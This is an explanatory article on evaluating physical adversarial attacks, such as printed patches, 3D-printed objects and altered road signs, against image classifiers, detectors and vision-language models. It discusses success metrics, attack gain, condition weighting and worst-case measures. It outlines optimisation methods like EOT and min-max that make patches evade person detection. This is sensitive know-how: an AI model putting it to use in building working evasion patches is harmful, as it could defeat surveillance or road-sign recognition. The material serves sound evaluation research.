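# Measuring the success of adversarial examples across viewing conditions, and predicting it on real objects

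## What is measured when an attack is tested on a printed or filmed object?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person can still recognize it. In the simplest case, the attacker changes pixels in the image file. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a digital attack. In a physical attack, the attacker acts before the camera takes the picture, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or wearing a printed shirt, and has no control over the pixels after that.

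The attack may use an adversarial patch, which is a flat printed pattern that covers part of an object or a person. It may instead use a 3D adversarial object, which carries the pattern over its whole surface, like the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle. The attacked model is typically a classifier, which returns one label for an image, or a detector, which returns a box around each thing it finds, with a label and usually a confidence score.

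### One object, many images

The camera's image of a printed patch changes with the viewing conditions, even though the patch itself stays the same. As the camera moves back, the pattern covers fewer pixels. As it moves to the side, perspective squeezes the pattern, and part of it may turn out of sight. Light shifts the colours, the lens and sensor add blur and noise, and the printer has already replaced some colours with the nearest ones it can make. The background, which the attacker can't alter, also changes.

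These effects can determine whether an attack works at all. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a binder, each photographed from many positions. From less than a metre away, the patches fooled a classifier in 62.57% of photographs taken within 15 degrees of the front, but in only 0.19% of those taken more than 45 degrees off it. At 1 to 3 metres, the rate beyond 45 degrees was 66.89%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of 30 patches against a detector at several distances, angles and light levels. The attacks weakened in brighter light and at greater distances. As the camera moved back to 9 metres, the detector's average precision, a score that is higher when its boxes are right, rose from 60% to 85%.

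A *condition* is one setting of distance, angle, light, camera and background. It acts as a function $t$ that maps the surface of an object, $x$, to an image, $t(x)$. A *transformation family* is the set of all conditions under consideration. A *transformation distribution* is a family together with the probability of each condition. Averaging over conditions always requires such a distribution, even if it just gives every test position equal weight. A *cell* is a group of similar conditions, for example 1 to 3 metres away and 15 to 45 degrees off the front.

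Attackers prepare for changing conditions with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker picks a transformation distribution $T$ and a wrong label $y^*$, then searches for the altered surface $x'$ that makes the model favour $y^*$ most strongly on average over $T$, at a price for every visible departure from the original:

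$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, $d$ is the visual distance between the altered and the original object, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. At each step the program draws new conditions at random, simulates the images, computes which change to the surface would raise the average, and takes a small step in that direction. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues simulated every rotation, lighting scaled by a factor of 0.5 to 2, errors in each colour channel, and camera noise. They note that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. EOT also raises an average log-probability, which is convenient to optimise but is not a count of successes; those are counted only when the object is tested.

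### When an attack counts as a success

For each condition $t$, the *success indicator* $s(t)$ is 1 if the attack achieves the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. In the definitions below, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the true label. In targeted misclassification, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer $y^*$, so $s(t)=1$ when $f(t(x'))=y^*$. In untargeted misclassification, any wrong answer will do, so $s(t)=1$ when $f(t(x'))\neq y$.

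An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether it is scored as targeted, where only the intended wrong label counts, or untargeted, where any wrong label counts. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) covered the arrow of a Right Turn sign with a printed pattern and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. A small road-sign classifier classified it as the intended Stop sign in 11 of the 15 photographs, which the paper reports as a targeted success rate of 73.33%. The labels in the other four were Yield or Added Lane, which are also wrong, so the untargeted success rate is 100%.

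The third goal is disappearance, where the attacker wants a detector to miss the object. Here $s(t)=1$ when the detector returns no acceptable box for the object. A box is usually judged by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, require a value of at least 0.5. They also ignore boxes with a confidence below 0.5, or below 0.3 for detectors that search for objects named in a text prompt. If the patch pushed a box's confidence just below the threshold, lowering the threshold can bring the box back and reduce the measured success, even though the patch and the photograph are the same.

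Under this rule, a box in the wrong place counts as a miss. This matters for vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and can answer with the coordinates of a box, often without a confidence score. Liang and colleagues pasted patches digitally onto images of people and tested eleven current models. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, failed on 20.1% of the counted images. In every failure it still returned a box, nearly always one that fitted neither the person nor the patch. If only a missing box had counted as a miss, the patch's measured success would have been zero.

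### Failures that happen without the attack

A detector also misses people who carry no patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that life-sized cardboard cut-outs filmed from 2 to 9 metres away generally became harder to detect with distance, even with no patch on them. A tester who counts every miss at 9 metres as a success for the patch therefore includes misses caused by distance.

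A "disappearance rate" can include many misses that the attack did not cause. Liang and colleagues ran their models on street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, filmed from a moving vehicle. With no patch in the picture, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B located the person in only 27.6% of the scenes, so a blank sheet of paper with no effect would have scored a disappearance rate of 72.4%.

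Yuan and Zhang therefore report *attack gain*, the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions:

$$\text{gain} = \text{failure rate with the attack} - \text{failure rate without it}$$

The failure rate without the attack changes with distance and angle, so it has to be measured and subtracted separately for each combination of conditions. A baseline measured up close is of little use for estimating misses at 9 metres. Targeted attacks hardly need this correction, because a model seldom outputs one particular wrong label by accident. In the simulations of Athalye and colleagues, the classifier gave unaltered images the target label 0.01% of the time. Yuan and Zhang therefore report plain success rates for targeted attacks and gain for the other two goals.

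The comparison without the attack can use a bare object or one carrying a harmless patch of the same size. Any patch hides part of a person, which can itself make a detector miss them, so Liang and colleagues use a plain grey square as the control. In the cut-out experiment, the figure wore a screen that showed the adversarial patches, a blank image and random noise in exactly the same position. In the digital part of the same study, patches of random pixels lowered average precision from 100% to 92.23% on the detector that the adversarial patches were made for, and to 77.68% on another detector, DETR. Comparing the attack with the bare object measures how much the attacker gains by wearing the patch, but a claim about adversarial patterns is tested more fairly against the grey square or the noise, because that comparison isolates what the pattern adds.

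Subtraction can understate an attack when the control already causes many failures, as Liang and colleagues point out. If a detector misses a person in 60 of 100 photographs with the grey square and in 90 with the adversarial patch, the gain is 30 percentage points. But the detector found the person in only 40 photographs with the grey square, and if the 60 it missed are all among the 90, the patch made it miss 30 of those 40, or 75%. Liang and colleagues report this second kind of figure, counting only images in which the model finds the person despite the grey square. Eykholt and colleagues had done something similar with the road signs, counting a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle.

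The drawback of counting this way is that hard photographs drop out, and which ones drop out depends on the model. For InternVL3-2B, only 305 of the 999 street scenes remained. Two models with equal conditional rates may therefore have been tested on quite different photographs. Gain avoids this by including every photograph. It seems best to publish the failure rates both with the attack and with the control, so that readers can at least compute the gain.

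Attacks that aim to create a false detection, rather than hide a real object, raise much the same problem. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) photographed printed patches of this kind and counted only detections that overlapped the patch with an intersection over union of at least 0.10. This excludes mistakes elsewhere in the picture, but if a patch is lying on a bench, a correct detection of the bench may still be counted.

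### What the percentage averages over

After scoring each photograph 0 or 1, the tester averages the scores. The result depends on what the scores are averaged over, which can be at least four things: the images or objects that carry the attack, the viewing conditions, the models under attack, or repeated shots under one condition.

Similar success rates can measure different things. The 73.33% reported by Eykholt and colleagues comes from testing one sign on one classifier under 15 conditions. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) reports 73.50% for a patch seen from the front, by default in a 20-second recording of a standing person from 4 metres away, at 10 frames per second. Those 200 or so frames repeat a single condition, so they show how steady the attack is at that spot but not how it performs at 8 metres or 40 degrees. They are also weaker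 evidence of steadiness than 200 separate trials would be, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A filmed approach, or *encounter*, mixes such repetition with changing conditions.

Other tests deliberately combine several sources of variation. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for classifiers, places its patches on images at random rotations and positions, so its success rate reflects differences between both images and placements. Athalye and colleagues tested each of 1,000 altered images under 1,000 random transformations, which allows a separate success rate to be calculated for each image before averaging. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a printed patch at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials at each of the nine combinations, and plotted the rates by distance and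 angle. With only 20 trials, 18 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%, even if the trials are independent.

Averages over models need the same care. Liang and colleagues attacked eleven models, each with a patch made for it, and the conditional success rate ranged from 9.2% to 78.3%. The mean of those rates would be the expected success rate against a model picked at random from the eleven, a situation that rarely arises in practice.

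Suppose a tester prints ten objects, photographs each once under the same ten conditions, and reports 90% success across the 100 photographs. Nine objects may have worked under every condition while the tenth, perhaps badly printed, never worked. An attacker could then discard the tenth and keep nine objects that worked in every photograph. Or each object may have failed under one condition, a different one for each object, so there is no bad object to discard and no condition that protects the defender. Or all ten may have failed under the same condition, such as a steep angle, and the defender can then place the camera at that angle. The success rate is 90% in all three cases, so readers need the table of results by object and condition to distinguish them.

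### Two invented patches

The same problem arises for a single object when the success rate differs from cell to cell. Take two invented patches, A and B, printed at the same size and worn by the same person in front of the same detector. The conditions fall into five equally likely cells. The rates below are the true shares of conditions within each cell in which $s(t)=1$. The detector always detects the person when neither patch is worn, so success rate and attack gain are equal.

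| Cell | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

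## What does the expected success rate tell, and what does it hide?

The usual way to sum up a table like this is to average it, which gives Patch A 0.78 and Patch B 0.71. Each average is an expected success rate, the probability that the attack works under a condition drawn at random from a stated distribution. Athalye and colleagues defined this quantity for targeted attacks in 2018, under the name *adversariality*:

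$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[C(t(x'),y^*)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the success indicator $s(t)$ for a targeted attack, and the indicators for the other two goals can take its place.

Nobody can test every condition, so the tester draws $n$ conditions from $T$, scores each one, and uses the share of successes as the estimate. If the draws are independent and the true rate is $p$, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The formula is the same whether the conditions vary only in angle or also in distance, light and background. At a true rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points with 100 draws and about ±2.5 with 1,000.

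If an attack has an expected success rate of $p$ and a camera takes 200 pictures under conditions that follow $T$, the attack will work in $200p$ of them on average, even if neighbouring pictures resemble each other. A defender needs this rate to estimate how many detections a patch will prevent over a month. The rate does not give the probability that the attack works at least once, or that it works in every picture.

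### The 2018 study of images and objects

Athalye and colleagues began with flat images. They took the first 1,000 pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and picked a random wrong label for each. They altered the pictures with EOT, then tested each one under 1,000 random transformations that rescaled it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted it within the frame, slightly changed its brightness, and added random noise. The classifier, Inception-v3, gave the intended wrong label 96.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across pictures. With 1,000 transformations per picture, sampling error is typically under one point, so most of that spread reflects real differences between pictures.

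They then simulated solid objects, using ten 3D models, among them a barrel, a dog and a taxi, with 20 random target labels for each. They rendered the resulting 200 objects in 100 random poses each. The mean success rate was 83.4%, and the standard deviation rose to 21.7 points, with a long left tail because most objects worked in most poses but some did much worse. The mean and standard deviation would have been almost exactly the same if 170 of the objects had worked 92.5% of the time and the other 30 only 32% of the time, in which case an attacker who printed one of those 30 would fail about two times out of three.

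The drop from 96.4% to 83.4% does not isolate the effect of moving from flat images to solid objects, because the distributions of viewing conditions also differ. The flat images turned by at most 22.5 degrees, while the objects could face any direction. The researchers also had to alter the objects far more visibly, by about 100 times as much per pixel on their measure of colour difference. They note that a wider distribution generally requires a larger alteration, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how visible the pattern was.

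The figure for the objects also depends on how the researchers tuned them. For each object and target, they tried four values of $\lambda$, the penalty on visible change, and kept a version that reached about 90% success on 100 held-out random transformations. (They write that they kept the smallest such $\lambda$, although in their formula a larger one makes the change less visible.) If the aim was the least visible version that passed, the tuning would bring success rates closer to 90%, even for objects that could have done better with a more conspicuous pattern. The mean of 83.4% would then partly reflect the researchers' choice of threshold. Since the mean is below 90%, some objects probably missed the threshold at all four values of $\lambda$.

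Tuning of this kind can also select a version that scored well by luck. A version with a true success rate of 85% will score at least 90 out of 100 about one time in ten, and each object had four versions to try. A fresh test removes this bias, because the chosen version's expected score is then its true rate. The researchers describe drawing random transformations again for the final evaluation, which suggests that the 83.4% is free of the bias. A tester who reports the same score used to pick the best version tends to overstate its success rate.

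For the physical test, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of photographs classified as the target label, assuming the photographs are independent.

| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label | Interval for target |
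|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% | 73–88% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% | 49–68% |

The photographs are probably not independent, because those taken a step apart carry overlapping information. If the 100 pictures of the turtle carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 63–92%. The photographer also chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving them up and down. Athalye and colleagues do not call these viewpoints random, because they did not draw them from any distribution. Strictly speaking, then, the 82% does not estimate adversariality for a known $T$.

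The targeted rate also doesn't show how the classifier labeled the photographs that missed the target. It gave a wrong label, whether the target or another, to 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs, while it recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other errors were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. All these rates were measured on one classifier, which had 78.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and they can't be used to predict how a current model would perform.

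### A flat average over poses

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, turned the idea into a standard score, *mean Attack Success over Transformations* (mAST):

$$\text{mAST}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar r_k,\qquad \bar r_k=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b r_k(u)\,du$$

The parameter $u$ is one aspect of the pose, such as yaw, the angle by which the patch turns sideways from the camera. $K$ is the number of target labels, and $r_k(u)$ is the success rate at $u$ for a patch made for label $k$. The score contains three averages. The researchers digitally inserted each patch into 320 images at every test setting and averaged the results over the images to get $r_k(u)$. They then averaged over the range from $a$ to $b$, weighting every degree equally, and finally over the 15 target labels.

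Because the expected success rate weights every degree equally, it depends on where the range ends. In the yaw experiment, the range was 180 degrees wide. Success fell steeply once the patch had turned about 60 degrees from the camera, and by 70 degrees it was almost always zero. For the five most effective target labels, patches trained on yaw of up to 60 degrees either way scored 0.52. A patch that always worked within the central 94 degrees and never outside them would get the same score, as would one that worked 52% of the time at every angle. If the tester narrowed the range to the central 120 degrees, the first patch's score would rise to 0.78, while the second's would stay at 0.52.

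The experiment on roll, the rotation of the patch within its own plane, shows that the choice of range can also change which patch looks stronger. For the five target labels of middling effectiveness, patches trained only in the upright position worked almost every time when upright but failed as soon as the researchers rotated them, averaging 0.06 over the full circle. Patches trained on every rotation had a lower peak but succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at every angle, averaging 0.49. Most road signs stand upright and a car's camera seldom tilts far to one side, so the patch that averaged 0.06 may well be more dangerous on the road.

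Averaging over target labels causes a similar problem. For yaw, the five least effective labels scored only 0.07 with the widest training range, which pulled the mean over all 15 labels down to about 0.35. That mean describes none of the groups well, and an attacker who can choose the label can do better by picking a more effective one. Lennon and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only average-case performance.

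### What recent papers average over

In recent physical tests, the distribution often comes from a small grid of camera positions. For *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed altered traffic signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. They took 18 pictures of each type of sign. The attack had an overall success rate of 78.3% against the classifier it was made for. The explicit grid is good, but it covers a small range, and success fell with distance even within that range. The researchers note that the prints were much smaller than real signs, so 1.5 metres corresponds to a longer distance on the road, but they do not give the equivalent distance.

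Ji and colleagues also selected which signs to print, choosing the examples that had transferred best to other classifiers in the digital tests. An attacker would do the same, so this is a fair way to measure what a careful attacker can achieve. But the 78.3% is an average over the chosen signs, so it does not estimate how often a typical output of the method would work once printed.

The same question about range applies to the pedestrian patch that Yan and colleagues tested at nine combinations of distance and angle. The distances were again 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, which they call near, medium and far for surveillance, but many surveillance cameras hang more than 1.5 metres above the people they film. They report the rate for each combination, so a reader can at least see which positions they tested and ignore those that don't apply.

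The weights may also depend on how many pictures the tester happened to take in each position. The overall success rate of 45.26% in Yuan and Zhang's study is an average over all physical photographs, so cells with more photographs count for more. Giving the eight cells equal weight lowers the rate to 39.3%. Both figures are too high for a camera that always stays more than 3 metres away, because the patches succeeded in only 24.70% and 20.24% of photographs in the two cells at that distance. Yuan and Zhang propose reporting the *operational envelope*, the set of conditions under which the attack succeeds, and they estimate it cell by cell.

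Some descriptions of a test give the transformation family but not the distribution over it. For *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the researchers filmed parked and moving cars with printed patches, in sun and shade, from about 40 metres above a side street and about 60 metres above a car park. A reader who wants to apply the result to another site also needs to know how many frames came from each combination. If most frames showed parked cars in the sun, the average success rate would mainly describe that condition.

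For a small pilot, it is more informative to list each outcome than to report a percentage. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists the outcomes of four tests with a printed patch on bottles. At 40 centimetres the detector labelled the bottle a chair, and at 50 centimetres with a slight turn, it labelled it a TV monitor. On two other bottles, at 54 centimetres, it gave the right label but put the box in the wrong place, once with a confidence of 0.81. The success rate is 100% if a misplaced box counts as a success and 50% if only a wrong label does. With so few tests, even four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate of about 40%.

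A "success rate" may count attacks that work at least once instead of averaging over conditions. *CAAP* (2026), which studies attacks on palmprint recognition, counts a targeted attack on a person as successful if the system assigns the intended false identity to at least one of 20 photographs. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of success, the attack would pass this test 88% of the time. This measure is reasonable for a scanner that allows many attempts, but it can't be compared with a per-photograph rate unless the number of successes among the 20 is known.

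*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) shows unusually directly how the distribution of viewing angles affects the success rate, although the attack was only simulated and the images come from radar. The attacker places metal reflectors on and around a military vehicle so that a classifier mistakes it for another type. With one reflector, the attack fooled the classifier in 99.2% of cases when the viewing angle was known, and in 47.3% when the true angle could differ from the attacker's estimate by up to 45 degrees. Part of this gap arises because the researchers tested the known-angle attack on the same image they had used to design it, but the task also became much harder. With four reflectors and no knowledge of the angle, the rate was 69.1%.

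According to Lemeire and colleagues, earlier studies of such attacks tested each one at a single angle. The 69.1% is lower than the rates in those studies, but it describes an attack that has to work from all around the vehicle. The radar data cover the full circle around every vehicle, but only three of the ten vehicle types appear at four radar elevations. The other seven appear at two elevations, just 2 degrees apart, and all ten types count equally in the mean.

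### When the weights change the ranking

The invented patches make it possible to calculate where a ranking flips. Let $w_i$ be the share of views that fall in cell $i$ and $s_i$ the success rate there. The expected success rate is

$$\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i=1.$$

With five equal shares, Patch A leads by 0.78 to 0.71. Now let cell 5 take a share $w$ of the views, and divide the rest equally among the other four cells. Patch A averages 0.95 over those four and Patch B 0.725, so the expected rates are

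$$A(w)=0.95-0.85w,\qquad B(w)=0.725-0.075w.$$

They are equal at $w=0.225/0.775$, or about 29%. Above that share, Patch B has the higher expected success rate.

| Share of views in cell 5 | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 29% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.69 |

A shift from 20% to 29% is small, and moving a camera from the end of a corridor to its side wall could cause a larger one if cell 5 stands for steep angles. The choice of weights also matters more for Patch A than for Patch B. A weighted average always lies within the range of the cell rates, so Patch B scores between 0.65 and 0.75 whatever the weights, while Patch A can score anything from 0.10 to 1.00. Someone who doesn't know where the cameras will be can therefore predict Patch B's performance quite well but Patch A's hardly at all, although Patch A has the better mean in the original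 test.

The difference between the patches is also easier to detect in cell 5 than in their mean success rates. A tester needs about 600 independent photographs of each patch, taken under randomly drawn conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between means of 0.78 and 0.71 at the usual 5% significance level. In cell 5, where the rates are 0.10 and 0.65, about 15 photographs of each patch are enough. A small test may therefore show clearly where one patch usually fails, even if it can't establish which patch is better on average.

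### What to publish beside the mean

A mean success rate should be reported with the distribution of viewing conditions behind it, in numbers. A phrase like "various distances and angles" describes those conditions only roughly. If the tester drew conditions at random, the ranges and probabilities are enough, and Athalye and colleagues' tables of simulated transformations are still a good model. If the tester used a grid or walked around with a camera, the number of photographs in each cell serves the same purpose.

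The success rate in each cell should come with that count. A reader can then redo the sum above with another site's weights. This works only for conditions that the test covered, so photographs taken within 1.5 metres can't be reweighted to give a rate for 10 metres. It also assumes that conditions within a cell are similar. A cell that runs from 45 to 90 degrees off the front may include some angles at which a patch works well and others at which the camera can barely see it, so two sites can have different rates in the same cell. The control needs the same breakdown so that readers can reweight the attack gain too.

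To show the spread across objects, it is most useful to report a separate success rate for each printed object, along with how many objects the tester made and how they chose which ones to test. A standard deviation is a fair substitute when there are hundreds of objects, as in the 2018 simulations. With five or ten prints, it is easier to list every rate.

The simplest way to provide all this is a file with one line per photograph, giving the object, the camera position, the light and the model's output. The tester already has this information, because calculating the mean requires most of it. Other researchers could then apply their own weights or definition of success, and compute summaries the tester left out, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst share of the conditions.

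## What does worst-case success mean, and worst for whom?

"Worst-case success" can refer to either end of a table like the one for Patches A and B. For an attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be, the worst case is a condition in which the object fails. For a defender who doesn't know where the attacker will stand, it is a condition in which the object works. The first quantity, success under every condition, is the minimum of the success indicator over the transformation family $\mathcal{T}$. The second, success under the chosen condition, is the maximum:

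$$s_{\min}=\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}s(t),\qquad s_{\max}=\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}s(t)$$

For a single object, each of these is either 0 or 1. Averaged over many objects, they give the share of objects that always work and the share that work at least once. The expected success rate lies between the two. Both shares depend on which conditions the family includes but not on how likely each condition is, so the choice of weights, which could flip the ranking of the two patches by their means, has no effect here.

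The invented patches tie on both measures if the measures are applied strictly, because each patch works under at least one condition and fails under at least one. Comparing the patches' lowest and highest cell rates is more useful.

| Summary | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cell | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Expected success rate, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Highest cell | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Patch B does better if the defender chooses where to place the camera, because it works at least 65% of the time in every cell, while Patch A works only 10% of the time in cell 5. Patch A does better if the attacker chooses the cell, because it always works in cell 1, while Patch B works at most 75% of the time in any cell. Yuan and Zhang's photographs showed that the success rates of real patches can vary almost as much as Patch A's.

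### An object that has to work everywhere

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, tested how much an attacker gains by optimising for the hardest condition instead of the average. They took tiny colour pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and altered each pixel by at most 3% of its range. They tested six versions of each altered picture and counted how often the classifier gave a wrong label. The table shows the success rates, in percent, on their model A, a small neural network.

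| Version of the picture | Averaging | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| As made | 89.20 | 87.86 |
| Mirrored left to right | 78.07 | 81.95 |
| Flipped upside down | 85.25 | 86.39 |
| Brightness changed | 88.48 | 86.48 |
| Gamma (mid-tones) changed | 89.34 | 88.01 |
| Cropped and enlarged | 79.97 | 83.22 |
| Mean of the six | 85.05 | 85.65 |
| Success on all six | 55.88 | 60.03 |

With averaging, the attack had a mean success rate of 85.05% but fooled the classifier on all six versions of only 55.88% of the pictures. The hardest version, the mirrored one, had a success rate of 78.07%. Success on all six is lower because different pictures failed in different versions, for example some only when mirrored and others only when cropped. If the failures had been independent, only about 38% of the pictures would have worked in all six versions, so the failures tended to fall on the same pictures. Similarly,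 when a tester has several printed objects, the success rate in the worst cell can be much higher than the share of objects that work in every cell.

EOT gives every version equal weight here, so it can raise the average by improving on versions that are already easy. Wang and colleagues let the weights change during the search:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

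Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $K$ is the number of versions. $F_i$ is the attack loss on version $i$, which is high when the classifier still favours the correct label. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. If a version is random, such as a crop of varying size, $F_i$ is the average loss over that randomness.

The last term penalises unequal weights. Without it, the maximum over $w$ would put all the weight on the version with the highest loss, and the search could become unstable as the hardest version changed. A very large $\gamma$ makes the objective a plain average, while a $\gamma$ near zero puts nearly all the weight on the hardest version.

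The program alternates between two steps. It first changes the pixels slightly to lower the weighted loss. Then it raises the weights of the versions with high loss and lowers the others, keeping the total at 1. If the picture stopped changing, and no weight reached zero, the weights would settle at

$$w_i=\frac{1}{K}+\frac{F_i-\bar F}{\gamma},$$

where $\bar F$ is the mean loss over all versions. With six versions and $\gamma=10$, as in this test, a version with a loss 1 above the mean would get a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.17. As the attack improves on that version, its loss falls and the weight moves elsewhere. On model A, this raised success on the mirrored and cropped versions by more than 3 percentage points each, and cost 1 to 2 points on the three easiest versions.

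Model A correctly labelled only 55.36% of the unaltered pictures, so success rates against it include many ordinary errors. The result doesn't depend on that weakness, because min-max optimisation also raised success on all six versions from 72.21% to 77.43% on model B, which had 84.18% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 9.39% over four models. The average gain in percentage points is 5.7.

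The gain can be much larger when the conditions differ more in difficulty. In another experiment, each altered picture of a handwritten digit was meant to fool four classifiers at once. Averaging fooled two of them at least 98.9% of the time but the other two only 59% and 65% of the time, and it fooled all four at once in 48.17% of cases. Min-max optimisation raised the rate for all four to 90.16%.

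Improving the worst case may lower the mean. When a single alteration was meant to work on ten different pictures, min-max optimisation lowered mean success on one classifier, VGG16, from 85.86% to 79.07%, but raised the share of groups in which all ten pictures worked from 22.40% to 30.80%. An attacker who needs only most of the pictures to work would prefer to optimise the average here.

Success under every condition also depends on how many conditions the tester includes. Wang and colleagues added a seventh version, rotated by 30 degrees, and made the attacks again. With averaging, mean success on model A barely changed, at 84.60%, but success on all seven versions was only 49.24%. For a fixed object, adding a condition can never raise the minimum, so two studies that report "success under all conditions" are hard to compare if one tested six conditions and the other 60. Wang and colleagues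 worked only with digital pictures, so physical tests are needed to establish whether the gain holds for printed pictures.

### An attacker who can choose the condition

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured the defender's worst case for ordinary pictures with no adversarial pattern. The attacker could only rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size.

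They used three methods to search for a transformation that fooled the classifier. Grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in total, and counted the classifier as fooled on a picture if any of them worked. Worst-of-$k$ search drew $k$ random transformations and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. With $k=1$ this tests one random transformation, and as $k$ grows it approaches a full search. Gradient search started from a random transformation and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the classifier's loss fastest. The table shows the percentage of pictures that standard classifiers still labelled correctly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

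| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One at random | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

On ImageNet, a random transformation lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the worst one on the grid lowered it by about 45. The worst-case drop can't be calculated from the average drop. If every picture had the same 36.6% chance of being misread after a random transformation, at least one of ten independent transformations would fool the classifier on 99% of pictures. The actual figure was 52%, because the classifier was easy to fool on some pictures and almost impossible to fool on others.

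Gradient search did barely better than a single random draw on ImageNet, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. The loss has many peaks as the angle and shift change, so a search that only moves uphill often stops on a low one. For many pictures, the angles that fooled the classifier were scattered among harmless ones. A tester who relied on gradient search would have reported 63% accuracy for a classifier that grid search brought down to 31%. Gradients work much better for designing the pattern, so it makes sense to use them for that and to search the viewing conditions by sampling or on a grid.

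The defences in the study show why a defender should measure both the mean and the maximum. Training the ImageNet classifier on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised its accuracy under a random transformation from 63.39% to 68.60%. Under grid search, where the attacker chooses the most damaging transformation, accuracy rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points.

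Training worked better when, at each step, the program made ten randomly transformed copies of a picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. Accuracy under grid search rose to 52.76% and did not fall on unaltered pictures, but training took about six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues then added a vote, in which the classifier labels several randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Together, the two defences raised accuracy under grid search from 31% to 56% on ImageNet, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 98% on MNIST. The transformations may not be responsible for more than half of the remaining errors on ImageNet, since the retrained classifier also mislabelled about 24% of untransformed pictures.

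The distinction between random and chosen conditions also applies to a patch, but the size of the gap doesn't carry over. Grid search finds the best transformation separately for each picture, even if only a narrow range of angles works. A person wearing a patch can choose roughly where to stand, but can't hold an exact angle to a camera while walking. The highest cell rate is therefore usually a better estimate of what the attacker can achieve than the success rate under each picture's best condition.

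With a patch, the worst case also depends on whether the tester looks for the highest failure rate or the highest attack gain. Suppose that at 9 metres a detector misses a person in 90% of photographs with the patch and 80% without it, and at 3 metres in 70% with the patch and 5% without it. The attacker should stay at 9 metres, where detection is least likely. But the patch raises the failure rate by 65 percentage points at 3 metres and only 10 at 9 metres, so a defence against patches should be tested at 3 metres.

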